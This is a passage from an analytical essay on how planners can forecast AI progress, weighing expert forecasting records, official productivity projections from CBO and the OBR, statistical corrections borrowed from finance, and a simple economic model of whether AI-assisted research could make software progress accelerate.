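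Five years of predicted progress apparently arrived within weeks, but a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, though between them they had solved three. The test also changes its problems regularly, so later models may score lower on a new set. The forecast was still too low, because the question counts the best score, which is already at least 33%. But it missed by only three programming problems, which is little to base a correction on.

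### When experts supply the inputs to a model

A planner can ask experts about the factors that determine an outcome, rather than the outcome itself, and use a model to combine their answers. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in 2023, estimates when transformative AI will arrive. It uses the measured relation between computing power and performance to estimate how much computing power such a system would need, then uses assumptions about spending, hardware and better methods to estimate how soon developers could have the equivalent of that amount. Epoch AI's default inputs mostly extend historical trends. Hadshar replaced three of these inputs with XPT forecasts and kept the rest.

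| | Epoch AI's default | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Algorithmic progress of 0.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year means that developers need about 37% less computing power each year for the same result, while 0.65 means 78% less. The gap in spending is even larger and affects the dates most. Over ten years, the cost of a training run doubles or triples at the superforecasters' rates, but growth of 34 to 91% a year multiplies it by between 19 and more than 600.

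Epoch AI's ranges have an 80% chance of containing the true value, while the XPT's run from the median low estimate to the median high one. Epoch AI could also draw on research that appeared after the tournament closed.

The participants' written reasons explain their low forecasts. Several teams thought that training costs had levelled off, citing spending cuts at Meta and Google and a shortage of text to train on. On algorithmic progress, one team noted that the computing power needed to match an early image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, but warned that such rates usually return to the average. That fall is 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, the top of the experts' range, and most participants had considered the trend and forecast slower progress.

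The same people gave much lower probabilities when the institute asked for the conclusion directly. A follow-up survey defined transformative AI by its effect, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Superforecasters put the chance of this by 2070 at 3.75% and experts at 16%. The Direct Approach model gives 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. The forecasters may have doubted that enough computing power would produce such a system, or that any system could raise output so fast. Or they may never have worked out what their separate forecasts implied. A planner who asked this panel for the components would plan very differently from one who asked for the conclusion.

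### Predictions about AI at work

Experts can also overestimate AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. With AI, the developers took 19% longer, which was nearly twice as long as the experts had predicted.

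Inside knowledge didn't make the developers' estimates accurate either. They expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Most people who say how much AI speeds up their work are making the same kind of judgement, without a comparison group to check it against.

The trial was small, and its tools are now old. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR considers its newer study too confounded to measure the current effect cleanly, but the participants' behaviour and interviews suggest that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The time saving that experts predicted may have come later than they expected, but the newer study cannot confirm that it is as large as they predicted.

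Planners should therefore be wary of applying a single correction for expert bias to all forecasts. Experts have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, but they greatly overestimated how much the tools would help these developers. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half, even though revenue, too, depends on how useful customers find the product.

### Whether a good short-run record carries over

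The XPT's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

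Track records may even reward forecasters for ignoring rare risks. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then people who say 0% have the better record. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Over 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, someone who always says 2% accumulates 0.98 points and someone who always says 0% accumulates 1, so even after 50 years the scores barely distinguish the person who understood the risk from the one who ignored it.

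The direct evidence on long-range forecasts is limited and mixed. Philip Tetlock, whose research established superforecasting, found in earlier work that expert predictions about politics and economics were hardly better than chance five years ahead. But Sempere also cites a 2023 paper on slow-moving political variables, in which experts looking 25 years ahead had an average Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Slow-moving variables are easier to forecast, however, and few people would count AI among them.

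The short-run record is relevant to the agency with a three-year testing budget. The XPT's settled questions had horizons of about two to three years, and its participants' forecasts of AI progress were much too low. Someone planning for 2040 has no comparable test. The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%.

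AI systems have begun to compete with human forecasters, and in September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events, for the first time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the margin could easily have been due to chance. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, so adding poor forecasters can make a pool less accurate. Bots can easily repeat a forecast every week, and their developers can test them on past events. Their victories so far have come on questions that resolve within a season, so they do not show whether bots can forecast accurately over longer periods.

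### What the questions actually ask

Small changes of definition can move a forecast by decades, so a plan built on a single date may depend mostly on how the question was worded. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others almost the same question about every occupation. Respondents put the 50% date at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

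Even a precise question may measure the wrong thing. The XPT's question about algorithmic progress relied on a public table of training efficiency that its owners rarely updated. One team noticed that nobody had submitted new entries, and some low forecasts assumed that nobody would. Those forecasters were predicting whether the table would be updated, but Hadshar's comparison treated their numbers as forecasts of AI progress.

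LEAP's scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 posed a different difficulty, because no instrument can measure which one has come about. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then presented the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is not the probability that it will happen. An expert who is certain of moderate progress, but thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid progress despite believing it has no chance of happening.

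The error in the LEAP survey may matter less than it seems if panelists ignored the question's wording. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many probably misread the question, which was long and complicated. If so, some answers are probabilities and others are guesses about colleagues, and no one can tell which are which. The institute corrected its report but maintained that the main findings stand. It defended the question because the answers can be scored. titotal would ask for the probability directly and add separate questions for scoring.

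LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its experts forecast when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a central date of 2050. An AI that transformed software, law and accounting but failed in one other office job would not count, so the 2050 date is no guide to when an ordinary employer will have to reorganise.

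Summaries of expert forecasts can also leave out important qualifications. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI matching them at forecasting, when the full report was more qualified. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in whether AI can match them, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

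Few of these questions were written to inform a specific decision. Sempere thinks forecasts are most valuable when someone commissions them for a particular choice, and finds that AI tournaments have mostly asked about the field in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* presents LEAP's tenth wave, which covers longer lives, fewer deaths and greater wealth. An agency can use it to learn what rapid progress might bring, but not to decide how long the tasks in its own tests should be.

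### How much experts add to the trend

In one LEAP survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the quantity the agency needs, METR's time horizon at 80% success. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the doubling times they imply.

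| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year of an eight-hour horizon | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

Experts and superforecasters predicted a doubling time for the rest of 2026 that almost exactly matched METR's original seven months, so their central estimate only repeated the old trend. Forecasters often extend past trends in this way. In the AI Digest survey, many people who explained their revenue forecasts had extended growth of two to three times a year, but revenue actually grew nearly five times. A planner who adds such forecasts to a trend line is counting the same evidence twice.

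After 2026, the experts' medians imply an abrupt slowdown, to a doubling every two and a half to three years. If it kept doubling every seven months, a horizon of 3.4 hours would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts may foresee obstacles that the chart doesn't show, such as limits on chips or electricity. They may also have answered the two questions separately, extending a trend line for one and choosing a reasonable-sounding year for the other. The medians can come from different people, so perhaps hardly anyone on the panel holds both views. Superforecasters, who were more cautious than experts about AI in the XPT, expected the eight-hour mark two years sooner than the experts did.

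The first of the two forecasts began to look too low before the survey closed. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. The best published value had doubled in 18 days, and nearly eight months remained for another model to pass the experts' 3.4 hours. This is only one model, and METR's estimates are rough for horizons this long. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the same thing happening to a METR employee's forecasts when they were only a month old, so anyone who relies on such a survey should check its date first.

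Broader opinions change much more slowly. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. This may be reasonable, since a few months of benchmark results need not change anyone's view of 2040. But a planner who waits for expert opinion to shift will learn late that the pace of AI progress has changed.

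The agency's planning depends on whether the experts forecast a slowdown from knowledge or out of habit. If horizons at 50% success followed the same path, doubling every 30 months, the agency's hardest tasks would need to grow from 16 hours to only 37 in three years. If horizons doubled every seven months, those tasks would need to reach about 560 hours. The median forecasts alone cannot justify planning for 37 hours. The agency would also need to know which obstacle the experts expect to slow progress and when, and then check whether it has.

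## The case for staying near long-run averages

Planners for a whole economy have a record about twenty times as long as METR's. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) cite the economist Charles Jones's finding that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time and changed how people lived and worked, but none of them moved the growth rate far for long.

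The average already includes the gains from those inventions. If growth would have slowed without them, AI may only keep the average where it is. Dynan and colleagues mention this as one way AI could have little effect on government budgets, since its contribution might grow while contributions from other sources shrink. A planner who adds a bonus for AI to the historical average could therefore be counting technological progress twice.

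There is also a statistical reason to distrust a boom. People tend to announce a new era after an unusually good run, which usually owes something to luck that won't last. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts, sees this pattern in productivity, or output per hour worked. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), productivity growth typically returns some of the way to its old path after a sudden rise or fall, though it has sometimes moved to a lasting new one. The new paths are easier to identify in hindsight.

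Share prices have behaved similarly. In the third quarter of 2025, American shares cost 28 times company earnings. They had been that expensive only twice before in this century, during the dotcom boom and in 2021, and prices then fell by about 46% and 25% respectively. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both times investors had paid for growth as if it would last.

Bayes' rule shows how much a boom should change a planner's mind. Suppose growth moves to a lasting higher rate in ten of every hundred decades. A boom of a certain size appears in nine of those ten, and also in 18 of the 90 ordinary decades. Only nine of the 27 booms, a third, then mark a lasting change. If such a boom appeared in only two of the 90 ordinary decades, nine of the 11 booms would mark a lasting change. A short boom is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change when the quantity often fluctuates, as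 productivity does, and stronger evidence when nothing like it has happened before.

### What official forecasters assume about AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, makes a very small allowance for AI. CBO estimates how much the economy could produce if it used labour and capital at their highest sustainable rates, based partly on total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector (CBO 2025). TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain, so it includes the effect of better technology. In its February 2026 outlook, CBO raised its projection of TFP growth in that sector by 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade to reflect AI, according to Dynan and colleagues. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

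That sector is about three quarters of the economy, so the direct effect is to raise total output growth by roughly 0.075 percentage points a year, which makes output about 0.75% higher after ten years. Faster productivity growth also encourages investment, which adds a little more. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO projects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI.

CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses use generative AI, but other changes, including an ageing population that holds back the labour supply, largely hide this gain. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) shows potential output growing by 2.1% a year until 2030 and 1.8% a year after that, because output per worker grows more slowly in the later years. The think tank AEI contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8% a year for actual growth with the 3.0% that the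 Trump administration expects.

CBO's stated uncertainty about growth is far larger than its allowance for AI. It sees a two-thirds chance that real growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, and the same chance that nominal growth will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. The second range is 2.4 points wide, or 24 times the AI adjustment. It includes errors about inflation, immigration and other factors, so an AI boost several times as large as CBO assumes could easily go unnoticed in the total.

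Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) allows more for AI but starts from weaker growth. In November 2025 it cut its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. That figure includes a boost from AI, which the OBR expects to increase as adoption spreads, adding 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. It thinks the effect could be larger after 2030, but that over the five-year forecast it could be smaller than the boost from computers and communications technology before 2008. In the OBR's optimistic scenario, a larger contribution from AI and a fuller recovery from past shocks together raise productivity growth to 1.5%. In its pessimistic scenario, productivity growth stays at 0.5%.

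The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) leaves its forecast for medium-term TFP growth unchanged from March and calls it "a highly uncertain judgement". If the OBR raised its estimate of AI's contribution between March and October, it must have lowered its estimate of other contributions by the same amount.

These forecasts also depend on whether AI raises the growth rate or only the level of output. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises growth only while people are adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. The dynamo had longer-lasting effects because it led to a stream of further inventions, as did the microscope because it helped scientists make discoveries.

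The forecast in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) mostly follows the light-bulb pattern. It estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of current output, but that its contribution to annual growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade as adoption reaches its limit. AI will still add a lasting 0.04 points to annual growth, according to the forecast, because the industries most exposed to it already tend to have faster productivity growth and will become a larger part of the economy. Output in 2035 is projected to be 1.5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

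So far the American data are consistent with such modest numbers. Productivity growth in the United States has risen in recent years, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) find that the increase probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. AI's effect on prices is easier to find, since demand from data centres has made memory chips and other equipment more expensive, enough to raise overall inflation.

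The same researchers think large and persistent productivity gains are likely later. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so one would expect a small effect in mid-2026 whether the technology will never matter much or has barely started to. The finding is good evidence against claims that a productivity boom has already arrived, but it provides little evidence about productivity in 2032.

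CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Douglas Elmendorf, a former head of CBO, thinks that is too low. Columbia Gorge News quotes him as saying he would now put in "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence". The fiscal-policy paper he co-wrote examines scenarios in which AI adds a further 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year for three decades, but doesn't assign probabilities to them. The 0.5-point case raises output by about 5% after ten years and 16% after thirty.

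A finance ministry might still plan on the smaller number. In the 0.5-point scenario, US federal debt after thirty years is lower by 39% of annual output, about half the increase CBO projects, so a government that adopted this assumption could halve the projected increase on paper. If it then spent the expected gain and the gain didn't come, it would have to borrow more, raise taxes or break promises. The OBR estimates that productivity growth 0.5 points below its forecast could add £40 billion to British borrowing, while growth 0.5 points above it could reduce borrowing by £50 billion. The sums are similar, but lower borrowing than expected is much easier to deal with than higher borrowing.

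### Borrowing from a related record

Investors face a version of this problem whenever they assume a return for an asset with little history, such as shares in a country whose stock market opened ten years ago. The average over those ten years may be high only because shares did well everywhere. In *Analyzing Investments Whose Histories Differ in Length* (1997), the finance professor Robert Stambaugh showed how to use a related asset with a longer record to correct for this. With one related asset, the correction is:

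adjusted mean = short-history mean + β × (long-run mean of the related asset − its mean over the short period)

Here β (beta) is the average change in the new asset's return when the related asset's return rises by one point. Investors estimate it from the years for which they have both returns.

Suppose the new market returned 12% a year over its ten years. An older market returned 10% a year over the same period but 6% over the past century, and β is 1.2. The adjusted mean is 12% + 1.2 × (6% − 10%) = 7.2%. The older market ran four points above its long-run average, and the new market tends to move 1.2 times as much, so 4.8 of its 12 points came from a good decade for shares in general.

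How much the longer record helps depends on how closely the assets move together. If their returns have a correlation of ρ, the short record covers S years and the long one T years, the variance of the adjusted mean is roughly

σ² · ((1 − ρ²)/S + ρ²/T)

where σ² is the variance of the new asset's yearly return. The plain average has a variance of σ²/S. With ten years of one asset and a hundred of the other, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the typical error by nearly half, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 12%. This leaves out the error in β itself, which can be large when the two records overlap for only a few years.

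### What an AI series could borrow

Computing power is the most promising related series for AI because it has a long history and its connection to AI progress is fairly well understood. Ho and colleagues estimate that AI capability grows by 0.55 units a year. About 0.3 of that comes from better methods, which leaves 0.25 for additional computing power. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.39 units, the amount used in training must have grown slightly more than fourfold a year (about 0.64 powers of ten).

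Growth that fast required rapidly rising budgets as well as better chips. Suppose that budgets stop rising and developers gain only from cheaper hardware, with computing power per dollar doubling every two years, a common version of Moore's law. That is 0.15 powers of ten a year. Using 0.39 as β, Stambaugh's formula gives:

0.55 + 0.39 × (0.15 − 0.64) = 0.36 units a year

Using the longer record would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from a little over four months to between six and seven, based on the line that Ho and colleagues fitted between their scale and METR's. The public agency with a three-year testing budget would then need to lengthen its test tasks from 16 hours now to roughly 750 hours, compared with about 6,000 at the faster pace. Even 750 hours is far above the 37 hours implied by the slowdown in the LEAP experts' forecasts.

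The correction is right only if growth in computing power returns to its slower long-run rate. An investor can treat a stock market's good decade as partly luck, but growth in computing power depends on how much AI developers choose to spend. Carollo and colleagues expect investment in data centres to increase further as companies build the ones they have announced. A planner might reasonably apply the correction only to the later years of a plan.

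Improvements in methods have no such related trend with a long record. Adding the contribution of cheaper hardware to Ho and colleagues' full range for methods gives a total of 0.16 to 0.56 units, or doubling times from about four months to more than fourteen months. The uncertainty about methods is therefore larger than the whole correction for computing power.

Economic growth has a long record, but forecasters can't use it in this way to adjust AI trends. Since 2019 time horizons have increased several thousandfold, while the effect on aggregate productivity has been small. A β estimated from those years would be close to zero, and the formula would return the recent AI trend almost unchanged. So on this method, 150 years of stable growth in output per person gives no reason to expect slower growth in the length of tasks AI can do. That record is relevant to how much AI will raise output.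 The agency could therefore use CBO's growth rate to estimate its future funding and METR's trend to decide how hard its tests should be, without contradiction.

Stambaugh's method also assumes that the new asset would have moved with the old one in the same way during the missing years. That is plausible for a country whose companies existed before its stock market opened, but it's hard to say what the assumption would mean for a language model in 1980. Researchers often start measuring something when it begins to improve, so a short record may contain an unusually good period that no related series reveals.

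### Gains that can happen only once

A long record can also mislead. In *The Equity Premium* (2002), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French asked how much of the past return on American shares investors could have expected. The equity premium, which is the extra return on shares compared with safe short-term lending, averaged 7.43% a year from 1951 to 2000. Projecting this average forward assumes that whatever produced it will continue.

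A share's return consists of its dividend and the rise in its price. Over a long period, prices can grow faster than dividends only if buyers pay more and more for each dollar of dividends. Fama and French therefore replaced price growth with dividend growth, and the premium fell to 2.55%. With earnings growth instead, it was 4.32%. Most of the difference from the premium based on price growth came from investors accepting lower future returns, which raised share prices relative to dividends and earnings. Existing shareholders made a large gain, but later buyers had to pay the higher price.

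For 1872 to 1950, the average return gave a premium of 4.40% and the dividend method gave 4.17%. Because the two methods had nearly agreed until the revaluation, the later record looked suspicious.

The distortion is worse in a short record. If a share's price rises from 20 times its dividend to 40 times, the change adds 1.4 percentage points to the average annual return over fifty years, but 7.2 points over ten. In a record as short as AI's, a single change of this kind could account for much of the trend.

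Hilton attributes the recent steepening in time horizons to one such gain, a rapid rise in the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer's total computing power grows fourfold a year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. The computing power used for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth has to fall back towards fourfold a year. If the 28-fold rate continued, reinforcement learning would soon need more computing power than the developer has in total.

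Fama and French could measure the one-off part because dividends and earnings gave them a separate estimate of sustainable growth. AI has no equally good estimate. Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power, and a run of one-off gains can look much like a steady trend. The safest way to use the idea is to ask which inputs grew to produce any fast recent rate and how much further each can grow.

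### Which record to choose

A planner who accepts this must still choose which long-run average to use. Britain's productivity figures show that the choice matters a lot, even within one country and one generation.

| Period or assumption | Average growth in output per hour | Gain over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 2.1% | 23% |
| 2010–2019 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 2020–2024 | 0.4% | 4% |
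| OBR assumption, November 2025 | 1.0% | 10% |

Staying close to the old average served the OBR badly after the financial crisis. For years its forecasters expected productivity growth to recover, but growth kept falling short. The OBR has acknowledged that its successive forecasts were too optimistic and that it lowered its assumption from around 2.2% to 1¼% over ten years. It made the changes in steps, and the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025), written shortly before the November 2025 cut, shows that the last big revision outside the pandemic was in 2017.

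The OBR had assumed that TFP growth would return to halfway between its pre-crisis and post-crisis averages. For productivity as a whole, halfway between 2.1% and 0.6% is 1.35%, close to the old assumption of 1.3%. The new assumption of 1.0% is only about a quarter of the way up from the post-crisis average. The OBR had gradually accepted that weak growth had become normal, but by then it had built too much growth into many budgets. A long-run average is cautious only while the conditions that produced it last. Relying on one for AI would lead to the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress.

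A much longer record changes the picture again, because growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as three periods, dominated by hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. Someone in 1500 who averaged growth over the previous thousand years would have assumed almost no growth, an assumption that would have held for two or three centuries and then failed.

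David Roodman of Open Philanthropy treated the acceleration as continuous in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his best fit, the median path reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss what the model implied about how unstable growth might be. On either account, the 150 years of stable growth are a short and possibly unusual part of a much longer history.

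Defenders of the modern average have good reason to doubt the early data. Researchers infer output in 5000 BC from rough population estimates and assumptions about living standards. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such figures are too unreliable to establish steady acceleration. They can't rule out a long period of slow growth followed by one exceptional change, the Industrial Revolution. Recent history also fits Roodman's curve poorly, since world output grew faster in the 1960s than it has in recent decades.

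The very long record is also little help in setting dates. Suppose a new period of growth were certain to begin in the next hundred years and equally likely to begin in any year. The chance that it would begin during a three-year plan would be only 3%. That justifies preparing a fallback for very fast growth, but is a poor reason to make such growth the central assumption.

But the 3% estimate is based on treating the next three years like any others, which someone who thinks AI is unusual will not accept. A common explanation for the ancient acceleration is that more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The cycle weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems able to do research could restart it, because companies can build computers much faster than populations grow. The choice of record therefore depends more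 on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development than on anything in the ancient data.

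## The case for assuming a change of regime

Past growth is a guide to future growth only while the same causes are at work. AI developers have changed how they make improvements within the few years that anyone has measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff writing their own code until 2023, taking short snippets from chatbots over the next two years, and then having coding agents write entire files. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026).

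An average over those years mostly describes research done by people. If AI progress ran at a steady pace for five years and AI assistance made it 50% faster in the sixth, the six-year average would be only 8% above the original pace. In Farmer and Lafond's data, more history made forecasts better, but here it would make them worse, because every added year comes from before the change. A planner who knows that a main cause of growth is new therefore has a reason to set aside past averages, however many years they cover, even before the change is visible in the data.

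After a change of regime, progress may run ahead of the old trend if AI takes over much of the research, or fall behind it if spending on computing power levels off. Computing power is another main cause of growth, and developers have multiplied it year after year by spending more, which they can't do forever. Whether progress speeds up or slows down, the planner has to work out a new rate from its causes, which is much harder than rejecting the old one.

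### How AI research could speed itself up

Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without human help. A simple model shows how strong the feedback has to be before growth speeds up.

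Let A be software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, training a model as good as last year's takes half as much computing power. Let X be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The parameter r is the number of times A doubles when X doubles, so in suitable units:

A = X^r

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a number of chips that doesn't change. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research a month. X therefore grows each month by an amount proportional to A, or k · X^r for some constant k. Dividing by X gives its growth rate:

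growth rate of X = k · X^(r − 1)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as research accumulates. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the AI's ability to find them.

Each doubling of A doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much total effort. If r is 2, that is 1.4 times as much effort at twice the speed, so the next doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, it is 2.7 times as much effort, so the next doubling takes 35% longer. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

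| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | about 10 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | just under 3 years |

With r at 2, the model produces infinitely many doublings within 41 months. No real software could do that, so r must fall at some point, but the model can't predict when.

The model also leaves out experiments, but AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Suppose research effort depends on AI labour with a weight of 1 − s and on experiments with a weight of s, and the computing power for experiments stays constant. Doubling A then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1 − s), and growth speeds up only if r is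 above 1/(1 − s). This means r has to exceed 1.5 if experiments have a weight of a third, and 2 if they have a weight of a half.

The bottleneck is worse if AI labour can't replace experiments at all, since extra AI researchers would then be no use without more chips. But more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. That helps less if the important discoveries only show up in very large models. Researchers have tried to measure how far labour and experiments can replace each other, but haven't found a clear answer.

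### How strong the feedback is now

Researchers can estimate r by comparing the growth rates of research effort and software efficiency. If both triple every year, they double equally often, so r is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly these figures, based on estimates of developers' staff, chips and training efficiency. A separate estimate of r for OpenAI is 0.95. Both estimates are so close to 1 that small errors in the data could determine whether r comes out above or below 1.

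Cunningham and colleagues also check the simple model's assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In Epoch AI's data, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the ECI, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other inputs. For that to happen, research productivity would have to rise by roughly 15% per point.

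The estimated gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Early estimates of how much AI helped programmers were not clearly above zero. By 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of around tenfold.

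The strength of this conclusion depends on which estimate of software progress one accepts. The paper lists several, and each implies a different r and a different threshold.

| Software progress measured | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r if research effort triples yearly | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
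| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training, the paper's choice | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 14% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The threshold is below 9% only in the last row. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. Concluding that the acceleration already sustains itself therefore requires accepting both the highest estimate of software progress and the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff.

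The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and AI's usefulness for research has probably risen fastest at the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the rate would be about 17% a point, above the paper's threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the agents have become much more valuable to researchers. Research effort may therefore also be growing much faster now than the paper assumes. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than 1.

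Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still raise growth considerably, so planners should allow for acceleration even if they don't expect self-sustaining feedback. On the paper's central figures, a 1% gain in software efficiency leads to nearly 0.6% more research effort, which eventually produces a further efficiency gain of nearly 0.6%. The next gain is about 0.3%, and so on. Together the gains total more than 2%, more than double the original improvement. If productivity only doubles instead of quadrupling, the total is about 1.4%.

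*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research, along with the rising difficulty of further progress. It implies that if the delay is long enough, this feedback could be real and still be hard to see in the charts.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power needed for that step, total efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, especially where results are easy to check. An acceleration might also stay confined to programming, mathematics and similar fields while AI improves at its old pace in messier work. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't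 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A test on one research problem

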